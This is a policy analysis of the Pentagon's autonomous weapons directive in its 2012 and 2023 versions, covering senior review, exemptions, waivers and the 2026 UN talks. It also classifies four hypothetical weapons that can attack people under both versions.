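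The opposing argument is that the rule depends on what the sensor detects rather than on who would be killed. A supervised gun that would sink a boat with ten people aboard may not need the approval from three senior officials that is required for an autonomous gun that would shoot one man at a fence. The people in the boat can surrender, but a system that recognises only hulls and speeds will not detect their raised hands. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous attacks on people face the same problem, because a ban on selecting humans as targets would still allow attacks on crewed vehicles unless it covered them too.

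Defenders of the exemption can answer that it does not make these attacks lawful and that an operator is supposed to be watching. They can add that the crew of an attacking boat have chosen to attack, unlike most people a machine might pick out near a fence. The last point is fair, but it depends on the system having identified an attack correctly, which did not happen with the Tornado, whose crew were flying home.

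The case for the object-based rule is therefore strongest for missiles, shells and drones, which rarely carry people and leave little time to respond. It is much weaker for crewed boats and ground vehicles, which may carry civilians and move slowly enough for an operator to approve shots at several of them. A narrower exemption could require operator approval for those targets while still allowing automatic fire against everything that flies. Crewed aircraft would remain a hard case, since some attack too fast for a person to approve each shot and others turn out to be friendly. Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul, and adding a sentence on crewed targets would be a small enough change to fit that description. The department could consider adding one during the annual reviews of the updated directive that the White House ordered.

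## Sending a weapon that selects people to senior review

An autonomous gun meant to shoot people at a fence fits none of the exemptions, so the service that wants it must take it through senior review. The directive lists points for the three reviewing officials to verify.

### When the request is due and who decides

The request comes from the head of the organisation that wants the weapon, for example the Secretary of the Army or the commander of US Special Operations Command. It must arrive before anyone decides to begin formal development. In the 2023 glossary, that decision for a major programme is "Milestone B", which moves the programme from maturing its technology to engineering a product. For smaller programmes, the decision follows the preliminary design review that ends the technology phase. A laboratory can therefore build an experimental drone that picks out people, and try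 it on a test range, before the three officials have approved it.

The second request is due before fielding. The 2023 definition of fielding applies however a weapon is bought, so a drone that troops take into combat needs approval even if the service calls it a prototype. A weapon the department develops and then fields needs both approvals. The wording implies that a weapon somebody else has already developed, such as a drone from an allied country, needs only the second approval.

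| Stage | Approvers in 2012 | Approvers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | The same three | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

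Since 2023, one of the officials who review a weapon's design no longer helps decide whether the finished weapon is ready. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, so they can check whether the finished weapon does what the developer promised in the first.

All three officials must approve, so one refusal is enough to stop a weapon. Neither version of the directive explains what happens if they disagree, sets them a deadline or requires them to give reasons. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 requires anyone who has waited 30 days for an approval decision to notify the secretary's front office. It is unclear whether that rule would apply to a counter-drone gun that also needed senior review.

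The 2023 version added the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the group's job is to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials, who still make the decision. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the General Counsel (the department's chief lawyer), the testing and AI offices, and the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the military, so an outside expert on how wounded soldiers behave, for example, could not join the group but could presumably advise it.

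### What the officials must verify

In 2012 the Department of Defense listed five points for the officials to check before development and six before fielding. In 2023 it raised the number to seven at each stage. The table sorts the points by subject.

| Subject | 2012, before development | 2012, before fielding | 2023, before development | 2023, before fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over the use of force | Design allows it | Demonstrated | Design allows it | Demonstrated |
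| Limits on engagements | Time | – | Time, area and other limits | – |
| Risks to non-targets | – | – | Design and planned use account for them | – |
| Protection against failure and tampering | In the design | In place | In the design | In place, with monitoring |
| Testing | Plans | Results | Plans | Results, and proof of quick reprogramming |
| Training and doctrine | – | Available and in use | – | Available and in use |
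| Clear controls and displays | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| The department's AI principles | – | – | Plans to follow them | Use consistent with them |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete | Preliminary | Complete |

Suppose a military service proposes a drone that searches a valley by itself and attacks men who carry rifles. Nobody approves the individual targets, so most of the human judgment lies in the decision to send the drone. The reviewing officials would have to ask what a commander will know when making that decision, including who lives in the valley and what else the software might mistake for a rifle.

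The limits on time and area matter more for this drone than for one that hunts tanks. A tank is unlikely to have civilians in it, but a valley that holds only fighters at midnight may have herders in it at dawn, some of them armed. A commander who intends a two-hour search of one slope has judged who is there, and that judgment soon goes out of date if the drone keeps flying.

Only the point about non-targets deals directly with people whom nobody means to attack. A Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians, shows the risk. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* relays a New York Times finding that operators directed the drone to the station and its software then chose the specific target. Investigators believe the software picked out propane tanks. A reviewer who asked only whether the drone could recognise a tank would have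 missed the main danger, which was to people nearby.

However, the criterion has a weakness. The design and planned use must account for these risks "consistent with commander and operator intent", so the standard is the level of risk that commanders and operators are prepared to accept. The law of war limits what they may accept, but the criterion adds no stricter limit.

It also appears only in the list for the first review, as does the check on time and area. If a finished foreign drone needs only the second review, the three officials never have to verify either point. They could still ask, and general policy requires every weapon to keep within the intended time and area. But the gap is strange, because the department knows least about the design of imported weapons.

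In the legal review, American military lawyers mainly consider whether a weapon is unlawful by its nature, which is a narrower question than whether a machine may select people. A weapon is unlawful by its nature if it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, if troops cannot direct it at a particular military target, or if a specific rule bans it. No treaty that the United States has joined bans autonomous weapons as a class. The rifle-seeking drone could pass if troops could use it lawfully somewhere, such as in a stretch of desert with only enemy soldiers in it.

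None of the points in either version mentions surrender, wounds or human targets as such. A reviewer who cares about surrender could best rely on the requirement, before fielding, that the weapon's capabilities, training and doctrine let people use it in accordance with the law of war. A drone that cannot recognise raised hands, with nobody watching its video, is hard to use lawfully wherever soldiers might give up. The reviewer could also argue that a soldier who has surrendered is now a "non-target", a term the directive doesn't define. Both arguments are reasonable, but three officials could work through the whole list correctly without ever discussing surrender.

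### How much testing would be enough

Testing plans must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". The 2023 text assigns the research and engineering chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it gives no figures.

To see how much testing a figure would require, suppose testers stage *n* encounters in which a man surrenders, and the drone holds its fire every time. If it would wrongly attack with probability *p* in each encounter, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, the highest error rate that is still reasonably plausible after a perfect record.

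After 300 perfect trials, the officials could therefore be 95% confident only that the drone kills fewer than one in every 100 people who surrender to it. To be equally confident that it kills fewer than one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 perfect trials.

Those trials would also have to resemble the conditions in which the weapon would be used. Actors who raise their hands in daylight are easier to recognise than a man lying in a ditch at night who waves a sleeve, and testers who repeat the easy case 3,000 times learn little about harder ones. Whether this burden is an argument against the weapon or only for more testing depends on a dispute that the directive's criteria do not address.

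### Turning an approved weapon on people

Approval covers a particular weapon for a particular use. Under the 2023 text, a modified version needs both reviews again if it differs substantially from the approved one in any of five respects, so that it falls outside what the officials approved:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended target sets
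- the countermeasures its makers expect from an enemy

Suppose the three officials have approved a drone that hunts armoured vehicles by itself. If its developer retrains the software to recognise soldiers, the service must go back to the officials because the target set has changed, even though the drone's body and warhead have not. The service must probably also go back if it wants to use the original drone in a city after getting approval for open desert.

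How well this protects people depends on the wording of the earlier approval. If that approval names armoured vehicles, soldiers on foot clearly fall outside it. If it covers "enemy ground forces", the developer can argue that infantry were always included. An official who wants to keep a weapon from targeting people should write the approval narrowly and state that it excludes them.

An update that adds motorcycles to the drone's target list would be hard to classify, because a motorcycle is a vehicle but the rider makes up much of what a thermal camera sees. It helps to find out whether the drone would attack a parked motorcycle. If it attacks only ridden ones, it is using the motorcycle to find a person, and the service should treat the update as a new target set.

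A different paragraph of the directive has a similar effect on weapons that never went through senior review. If an update takes an exempt gun outside its exemption, the gun needs senior approval as a new weapon.

The 2012 version had no specific rule for modified versions of approved weapons, but it already required commanders to get "specific approval" for any use outside the exempt categories. Permission to attack vehicles was hardly specific approval to attack people, so a weapon retrained to attack people should still have needed new approval. The 2023 text makes this requirement explicit, so developers have less room to call retraining routine maintenance.

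The obstacle is purely procedural, though. The 2023 version also requires proof, before fielding, that troops or engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety measure, since a drone that mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles needs a fix within days. But easy reprogramming also means that a drone built to find vehicles may need only new software to find people. Its warhead might be poorly suited to attacking people, but nothing in the machine would prevent that use.

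### The Deputy Secretary's waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, can waive senior review of a weapon when the military need is urgent. For example, the commander of a base under nightly ground attack might need, within a week, a gun tower that selects attackers by itself, but a full review could take months.

The 2012 directive lets the policy chief, the acquisition chief "and" the Chairman request a waiver, which can be read as requiring all three to agree. The 2023 version joins its four officials with "or", so any one of them can make the request. An official who failed to persuade a colleague during the review could apparently ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver instead. The need would still have to be urgent, but the directive does not define urgency.

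The 2012 waiver clause allowed the Deputy Secretary to set aside the requirements "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 clause drops that exception and covers the whole section on senior review, including its two points about legal review.

The waiver does not allow the services to field a weapon that no lawyer has examined. A separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, requires the services to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify, and to ensure that the review addresses the law of war. That paragraph refers to two other directives, on acquisition and on the law of war, which the waiver does not cover either. The drafters may therefore have thought the old exception unnecessary.

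Senior review calls for a preliminary legal opinion before development and a complete one before fielding, both in coordination with the General Counsel. The surviving paragraph mentions neither the two stages nor the General Counsel, so the lawyers of the service that wants the gun tower might do the whole legal review. These lawyers review most of the department's other weapons, and the General Counsel still has a general duty to coordinate "significant legal issues in autonomy", which a gun that picks out people surely raises. But the waiver can remove the guarantee that someone outside the service will read the opinion before the gun is switched on.

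The rest of the directive, including its rules on human judgment, testing and training, also still applies under a waiver, but the three officials no longer check that the weapon meets those rules.

Neither clause sets an end date for a waiver, requires a review after the emergency, or treats weapons that select people differently from weapons that select radars. The Deputy Secretary could add an end date or a later review to an individual waiver. An end date would be an obvious condition for the gun tower, since the equipment would usually remain in service after the attack on the base had ended.

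### What the public knows about reviews

Very little is public about how the department has used this procedure. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) found that Pentagon officials did not discuss which weapons had been through the review, were in it or would face it, and seemed to be following an unwritten rule.

The directive does not require officials to publish requests, approvals, refusals or waivers, although legislators may learn more from reports to Congress. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the department's silence whether the reviewing officials have approved a weapon that selects people, refused one, or never received a request, or whether the Deputy Secretary has granted any waivers.

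Just Security noted in July 2026 that no deployments had been reported, but that concerns only use in the field. A weapon can pass the first review years before anyone fields it, and some never reach the second. The article names Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one that could eventually become fully autonomous. It would then need senior review if the craft attacked anything beyond what the exemptions allow. The article does not report whether anyone has requested a review.

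There are decent reasons to keep individual cases secret. An enemy who learned that a drone under review recognises soldiers by the shape of their rifles would wrap the rifles in cloth. But a yearly count of requests, approvals, refusals and waivers would not reveal such details, and it could include how many of the weapons selected people. Without these figures, both sides of the argument about senior review have to guess how it works.

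### Whether review is enough without a ban

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School object to the basic design because, in their view, a review with no prohibition behind it can help bring autonomous weapons into use. That seems plausible. The review gives a project that might otherwise have seemed unthinkable an office to apply to, a list of conditions to meet and, if it passes, three signatures. Its supporters can then cite the approval as evidence that the weapon is responsible.

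The officials are also not independent of the department that wants the weapon. They may be conscientious, but their job includes keeping American forces from falling behind.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting the law of war, instead wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target humans. The treaty would allow others under restrictions, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a Turkish broadcaster's report.

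The ICRC's proposal and the Pentagon's directive distinguish between weapons in much the same way. Both allow a supervised gun that intercepts missiles, subject to conditions. The directive requires three senior officials to review a gun that selects people as targets, whereas the ICRC would ban it.

The argument for forbidding weapons that select people is partly practical and partly moral. The practical objection is that sensors are poor at judging a person's status. The moral objection is that a person should not be killed for matching a pattern when nobody has considered his case. Better sensors would weaken the practical objection, and enough error-free trials might even defeat it in some settings, but no test result would answer the moral one.

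Defenders of the present policy reply that existing law already governs attacks with any weapon. A commander who launches a drone that cannot attack within the law of war in the place it is sent already breaks that law. The United States has long taken roughly this position at the UN, and has argued that automation might make attacks more accurate. Frightened young soldiers also misidentify people, so on this view a ban could rule out a weapon that would have killed fewer people by mistake than the soldiers it replaced.

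That is a serious reply, and it would be decisive if someone could show that the comparison holds in realistic conditions, but so far it is mostly a hope. It also leaves a problem of responsibility. When a soldier shoots a man who has surrendered, a court can ask what the soldier saw. When a drone does it, the testers may have reported their results honestly, the officials may have accepted those results, and the commander may have acted reasonably in relying on them. The law still applies to each of them, but a court may find that none of them did anything wrong.

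The Pentagon's revised targeting publication of April 2026 concedes part of the critics' case. According to NDTV, it says that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

Defenders also argue that review deters weak proposals, because a service that must convince three senior officials twice will fix or drop a badly tested weapon before bringing it to them. This is plausible, since few colonels want to brief the Vice Chairman on a weapon that hit the wrong target in testing. It is also almost impossible to check, because there is no public record of proposals that were never submitted.

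The best available evidence on whether the directive deters projects is ambiguous. A former official recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought the policy banned autonomous weapons. If they did, the directive held projects back, though partly because people misread it. Deterrence based on a misreading stops good proposals along with bad ones, and it fades as officials explain the policy more clearly, which was an aim of the 2023 revision.

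Much of the disagreement is about whether the wrong lies in the kind of weapon or in particular attacks. Anyone who thinks a machine should never select a person will find even a strict review useless. For someone who judges attack by attack, the quality of the review is decisive, and the department's silence should be more troubling than the lack of a ban. A middle course would be to keep the review but refuse weapons that select people by default, unless the service could show why an operator could not select the targets instead. The present criteria don't require the service to show this, although it seems the obvious question for most slow-moving human targets.

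### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed a ban at the UN for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

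In September 2026 the treaty's members agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, Outlook India reported. In October a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations on an instrument. By the ICRC's count, 163 states backed that call.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the major military powers that opposed the approach. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*,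 says Russia blocked formal negotiations. Both accounts can be true, because under the consensus rule Russia's objection alone would have been enough.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The Stop Killer Robots campaign considered the result weakened.

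Both reactions are fair. Earlier rounds produced discussion and draft text, and this one at least commits governments to writing an instrument. But the countries that opposed a binding treaty in November can oppose it again in 2028 under the same consensus rule.

The outcome changes nothing for now for an American service with a weapon that selects people. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that accept it, and the United States could decline. The large majority behind the October resolution could also write a treaty outside the convention by majority vote, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. If the United States stayed out, as it has with the landmine treaty, the Pentagon's senior review would remain, but allies that had joined might be reluctant to host the weapons approved there.

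## Four weapons that can attack people, classified under both versions

Four hypothetical weapons show how the rules work together: a gun on a base perimeter, a loitering munition that searches for armed people, a drone that finishes its attack after losing its link, and a ground robot that defends itself. Each resembles real weapons, but the distances, speeds and numbers in the scenarios are assumptions. The classifications are interpretations of the directive's text, because the department does not publish its own.

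The same questions apply to each weapon, in this order:

1. Has an operator selected the person or thing that the weapon attacks?
2. Does the weapon have a mode in which it is meant to select targets by itself?
3. If it does, does that mode fit an exemption?
4. Is the target materiel?

If the answer to question 1 is yes and the answer to question 2 is no, the weapon is semi-autonomous and goes through the ordinary process. Question 4 then makes no difference, because semi-autonomous weapons may attack people without senior review.

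### A gun on a base perimeter

A machine gun is mounted on a tower at a base, and its operator sits in a control room 300 metres away. Cameras and heat sensors on the tower detect people and drones. The gun could have an approval setting, an override setting or a drone setting.

In the approval setting, the gun turns towards a person at the fence and waits. The operator studies the video and presses a button to fire at them. Because the operator selects the target and the gun has no autonomous mode, it follows the ordinary process under both versions. Under the 2012 version, an uncrewed platform also must not pick new targets when its link fails. The tower probably counts as an uncrewed platform, since the 2012 glossary includes any land platform whose operator is not on board.

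The result would change if the operator could press the button once to approve "everyone who comes to the fence tonight". The operator would then be approving a class of people, most of whom they had never seen, and the gun would select the individuals.

One button press per person is enough to keep the gun semi-autonomous, but it may not give the operator much control. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) covers a September hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. For the tower, a useful audit log would record what the operator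 saw before each press and for how long. The log would not change the classification, but it could show if operators took only two seconds on average to approve a target.

In the override setting, the gun sounds a warning, waits eight seconds and fires unless the operator presses stop. No operator has selected the target, so the gun is a supervised autonomous weapon. It meets most of the conditions for the local-defence exemption because the base has people in it, an operator can halt the gun, and attackers who can sprint from cover to the fence in ten seconds leave little time to respond. But its targets are people, whom the 2012 version expressly excludes and the 2023 version excludes by allowing only materiel targets, so the gun needs senior review under both.

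Loading the weapon with rubber bullets would not exempt it from senior review, because the exemption for non-lethal force does not cover projectiles or human targets. Requiring the operator to act before each shot would exempt it, because the override setting would then work like the approval setting.

Perhaps no American service had taken such a gun as far as formal development by 2019. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that year that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review, though the outlet pointed out that a weapon could have received a waiver. The statement doesn't cover later years, and Pentagon officials have since declined to discuss individual weapons.

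In the drone setting, the gun picks out small drones and fires at them while the operator watches. It is autonomous, but drones are materiel, not humans, so the gun goes through the ordinary process under both versions if the attack is urgent or massed. If the gun is on a hill two kilometres outside the base, only the 2023 exemption clearly covers it.

Breaking Defense interprets the 2023 wording as allowing such a remote gun to keep firing when the network is down and no supervisor is on site. That reading seems too permissive, because a gun that nobody can stop after the network fails arguably no longer counts as supervised.

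If one gun has all three settings, the override setting means the whole gun requires senior review under the 2023 text, and probably under the 2012 text too. Without that setting, the gun shoots at drones by itself and at people only when an operator selects them. Under a literal reading of the 2023 text, it still requires review, as with the two-mode ship's gun, but a more practical reading matches each setting to its own exemption.

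### What the SGR-A1 can and cannot settle

The closest real weapon is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin built for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Several of its features are undisputed. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, it uses heat and motion detectors to find people and alerts a command centre. It treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy, then tries to identify the person by voice recognition and an access code. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*, a trade-press report, lists machine guns that fire real or rubber bullets and an acoustic device whose tone can make intruders nauseous.

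Whether the gun can fire without a person's command is disputed, and the answer decides its class.

The evidence for an automatic mode comes mainly from outside the company. Lawfare traces the claim to 2007, when Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told the engineering institute IEEE that a human should make the final decision about shooting. Lawfare infers that the robot can make that decision itself. The inference is weak, because an engineer could say the same about a gun with no automatic trigger. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research is better evidence because it describes an autonomous function directly. Lawfare also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin.

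Samsung Techwin spokesperson Huh Kwang-hak, however, said in 2010 that the robots could watch automatically but could not automatically fire at the people or objects they detected. Sales literature quoted by IFSEC Global describes the weapon as a "remote controlled system". A Human Rights Watch (2012) photo caption also describes the gun as firing if a human grants the command, although the group had good reason to highlight an automatic mode. Samsung Techwin knows its product best, but it also had a reputation to protect. Both accounts could be true if an early prototype had an automatic mode that the company removed before selling the gun, but that is a guess.

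If the company is right, the SGR-A1 matches the approval setting and would follow the ordinary process under both versions. If the report for the Navy is right, the gun has an autonomous mode that can attack people. It would then need senior review under the 2023 text, and probably under the 2012 text, even if soldiers always used the other mode. The directive does not bind South Korea, so this would matter only if an American service wanted the gun. That service would need senior approval only before fielding, because someone else has already developed the gun.

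The presumption that everyone in the zone is an enemy does not amount to operator selection, because it applies to a place, and the people it covers change whenever someone walks in. It can also be false, since North Korean soldiers have crossed the zone to defect. The Human Rights Watch photo shows the gun being tested with a surrendering soldier. That is reassuring about the design, but a gun that recognised every surrender and fired by itself at everyone else would still be autonomous.

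### A loitering munition that searches for armed people

A commander sends a loitering munition to search a 2-kilometre by 2-kilometre square of valley floor for 30 minutes and attack anyone carrying a rifle. The munition flies at 25 metres per second and its camera covers a strip 100 metres wide, so it searches 2,500 square metres each second. It needs about 27 minutes to search all 4 square kilometres, so it has time for one complete pass.

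The commander knows the area, the time limit and the target description. For question 1, an operator would also have to select either individuals or a specific target group. The best argument that an operator has done so is that a definite number of armed people, perhaps eight, are in the square at launch, and the order selects those eight.

But people can enter and leave the area during the search. If armed people are spread evenly over the valley at a density *d* and wander in random directions at an average speed *v*, then *dvP*/π of them enter an area with a boundary of length *P* each hour. With two armed people per square kilometre, an average speed of 2 kilometres per hour and a boundary of 8 kilometres, about ten enter every hour. During the half-hour search, about five enter and about five leave.

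The munition may therefore attack five people who were elsewhere when the commander gave the order, and more than half of the original eight may have left. The order covers the newcomers because they also fit the description, so it is an order to attack a class of target within a boundary. The boundary does not make that class a discrete group.

The problem would remain even if the same eight people sat still in the valley all afternoon. If nobody had observed them, the commander still could not say who they were or even that there were eight, so the munition would have to determine both.

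The munition is therefore autonomous. If an operator can call it off, it is also supervised, but no exemption covers it with or without supervision. It seeks out people rather than intercepting an attack on a base, a vehicle or a ship, and people are not materiel. It therefore needs senior review under both versions.

The munition would still need senior review if people were taken off its target list. If it searched the same square for parked army trucks, it would be attacking materiel, but it would not be defending anything. It would not need review if it sent each sighting to an operator, who chose whom to attack, and had no mode that let it attack without that choice.

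Similar weapons already exist. Just Security describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. It can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets where jamming blocks radio control. If those reports are accurate, it would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. The 4-square-kilometre search for armed people is an assumption, not a documented V2U mission.

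Better recognition of rifles would matter to the officials conducting the senior review, but the munition would still need that review. Combat experience suggests how hard such recognition is. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

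Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. He writes that a figure at a window in a ruined street could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot, and that telling the difference takes judgment about intent and context. A supporter of autonomous weapons could use the same story to argue that humans with every advantage also shoot the wrong people. Ramos concedes that AI might have helped that day by flagging contradictions between the reports. Such a system would differ from the munition because a person would still have chosen the target.

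### A drone that finishes its attack after jamming

An operator watching video from a small attack drone sees a soldier 600 metres ahead of it and marks him. The drone flies at 15 metres per second, so it needs 40 seconds to reach him. A jammer cuts the link when the drone is 400 metres from the soldier, and the onboard guidance controls the drone without the operator for the last 27 seconds.

The answer to question 1 is yes because an operator has selected the soldier. The drone has no mode for choosing anyone else, and both versions allow a semi-autonomous weapon to home in on a selected target. The soldier is not materiel, but this classification doesn't require a materiel target. The 2012 rule on lost communications also allows the attack, because the operator selected him before the link failed. The drone therefore goes through the ordinary process under both versions. The Switchblade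 600 is the nearest documented case, though the soldier, the distances and the jammer are assumptions.

The result is less secure than it looks, because trackers lose people. Suppose the soldier drops into a trench and the camera cannot find him for six seconds. Running at 5 metres per second, he could be 30 metres away in either direction. If other soldiers stand every 10 metres along the trench, six of them are within the stretch he could have reached, so the drone now has seven people to choose from. What its designers programmed it to do next determines its class:

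- If it breaks off and flies away or crashes harmlessly, it remains semi-autonomous.
- If it dives at the spot where it last saw him, it probably remains semi-autonomous too, since its target is still the man the operator marked. It may kill somebody else, which would be an unintended engagement.
- If it looks for him by features that single him out, it works much like a homing munition that locks on after launch, and its users could hardly meet the condition for those munitions in a crowded trench.
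- If it attacks the nearest human shape, it has selected a new person. It breaks the 2012 rule, and under the 2023 text it has an autonomous mode, so both versions send it to senior review.

An operator who marks one soldier has not selected the others in the trench. Developers may still want the drone to attack the nearest human shape, because breaking off wastes a drone and the other soldiers in an enemy trench are usually lawful targets too, and a commander might be content with that outcome. If the commander wants the drone to be able to attack any of the seven, the operator can select all seven as a group before the link fails, provided they are in view.

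### A ground robot that defends itself

A wheeled robot carries ammunition to a platoon at the front, with its operator 3 kilometres behind. Its machine gun automatically fires at whatever attacks the robot, and the operator can stop it.

Under the 2012 text, the gun needs senior review even if it fires only at drones, because the local-defence exemption covered only crewed platforms and this one has no crew. The 2023 text exempts supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets, so the gun follows the ordinary process if it fires only at equipment.

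Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, noticed this soon after the reissue. His example was Spot, the robot dog, carrying supplies and an automatic cannon. He told Breaking Defense that if Spot wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight, "so long as Spot doesn't target humans". He also thought the word "defending" was very broad, because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could pass as defending the drone. Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, has pledged not to arm its robots, so the cannon is hypothetical.

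Kallenborn was right that the change makes such weapons easier to develop. The exemption also covers uncrewed vessels, so armed jet skis like those of Project Whiplash could benefit too, as long as their automatic fire was defensive and aimed at boats or drones. He was also right that tanks are a strange part of the rule, since they usually have people inside. A tank is materiel with or without a crew, so the robot may select it. If the crew climb out and run, however, a gun that follows their body heat has selected humans, and a robot built to do that needs senior review.

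Many attackers will be on foot from the start. Suppose six soldiers with rifles leave a treeline 150 metres away and run at the robot, reaching it in 30 seconds. The exemption does not cover shooting at them, even though that would be defending the robot in the ordinary sense, because they are people, not materiel. A robot whose automatic mode shoots at them therefore needs senior review under both versions.

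A service that wants to stay in the ordinary process has to let the operator choose the targets. If the gun needs 5 seconds to aim and fire and the operator needs 10 seconds to judge each person, the operator can approve only two of the six before they arrive. But six soldiers running together in view are a specific target group, so the operator can approve all of them in one decision. Even if that decision takes 20 seconds, the gun can fire 5 seconds before they reach the robot. The operator has to be right about all six, though, and could easily include a farmer running away from the same treeline by mistake.

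It also relies on the link. If the attackers jam the link, nobody can select them, and the robot must not fire at them by itself. It may also have to stop firing at equipment, because an operator who cannot intervene is not supervising. The service might then lose the robot and its load. That would be a real loss to a platoon waiting for ammunition, but a much smaller one than losing a ship with its crew, so self-defence is a weaker reason for automatic fire at people here than it would be for a crewed vehicle.

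A robot that fires automatically at drones but needs an operator's approval to fire at people raises the same problem as the tower gun, because it has two modes. Under the practical reading it goes through the ordinary process, and under a literal one it goes to senior review. The table uses the practical reading for any weapon with one mode for equipment and another for people, and treats each setting of the tower gun as a separate weapon.

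| Weapon | Has an operator selected the target? | Autonomous mode? | Exemption and target | 2012 result | 2023 result | Fact that would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower gun, operator approves each person | Yes | No | Semi-autonomous, so people are allowed | Ordinary process | Ordinary process | One approval covers anyone who turns up later |
| Tower gun, fires at people unless stopped | No | Yes, supervised | None, because people are not materiel | Senior review | Senior review | The operator must act before every shot |
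| Tower gun, fires only at drones | No | Yes, supervised | Local defence against materiel, if the attack is urgent or massed | Ordinary process | Ordinary process | It also selects people, or nobody can stop it |
| Munition searching 4 km² for armed people | No, only a class of people in an area | Yes | None, because it is not defending anything and people are not materiel | Senior review | Senior review | An operator picks each person it finds, and it cannot attack otherwise |
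| Drone finishing an attack on a marked soldier | Yes | No | Semi-autonomous, so people are allowed | Ordinary process | Ordinary process | After losing him, it attacks the nearest person |
| Robot firing automatically at attacking equipment | No | Yes, supervised | Since 2023, defence of uncrewed vehicles against materiel | Senior review | Ordinary process | Its automatic fire follows a crew out of their vehicle |
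| Robot firing automatically at attackers on foot | No | Yes, supervised | None, because people are not materiel | Senior review | Senior review | An operator selects the attackers, singly or as a group in view |

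## Verifying a classification and tracking changes to the rules

The classifications of the four weapons are an outsider's reading of the directive. Inside the Pentagon, the organisation that wants a weapon interprets the directive first and is not required to publish its conclusion. The rules may also change soon, because the White House wanted a new version of the directive by September 2026.

### Who decides that a weapon is exempt

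The directive does not specify who classifies a weapon. It requires the heads of the military services, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies to submit "any autonomous weapon system for which approval is required", so they have to work out which weapons require approval. An Army office that wants a tower gun therefore decides whether the gun is exempt. It sends a request for senior review to the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office only if it decides the gun is not exempt.

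In 2023 the Department of Defense made its acquisition chief responsible for ensuring that purchasing guidance requires officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review. They should do this before formal development and again before fielding, whichever purchasing route they use. The requirement covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as exempt autonomous ones, so it applies to a drone that attacks only soldiers whom an operator has marked.

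This provision is weaker than it looks because it depends on guidance that another office has to write, and its sentence on timing uses "should" where most of the directive uses "will" or "must". It doesn't specify who signs the determination, what evidence must support it or who reads it afterwards. A single line stating that the weapon is semi-autonomous might satisfy the provision.

A record that somebody could check later would need more. For the tower gun, it would cover:

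1. every setting the gun has, including any the service does not plan to use
2. who selects the target in each setting, and what the operator sees first
3. the exemption claimed, and every kind of object that would trigger the gun
4. what the gun does when its link fails
5. the version of the software and the version of the directive
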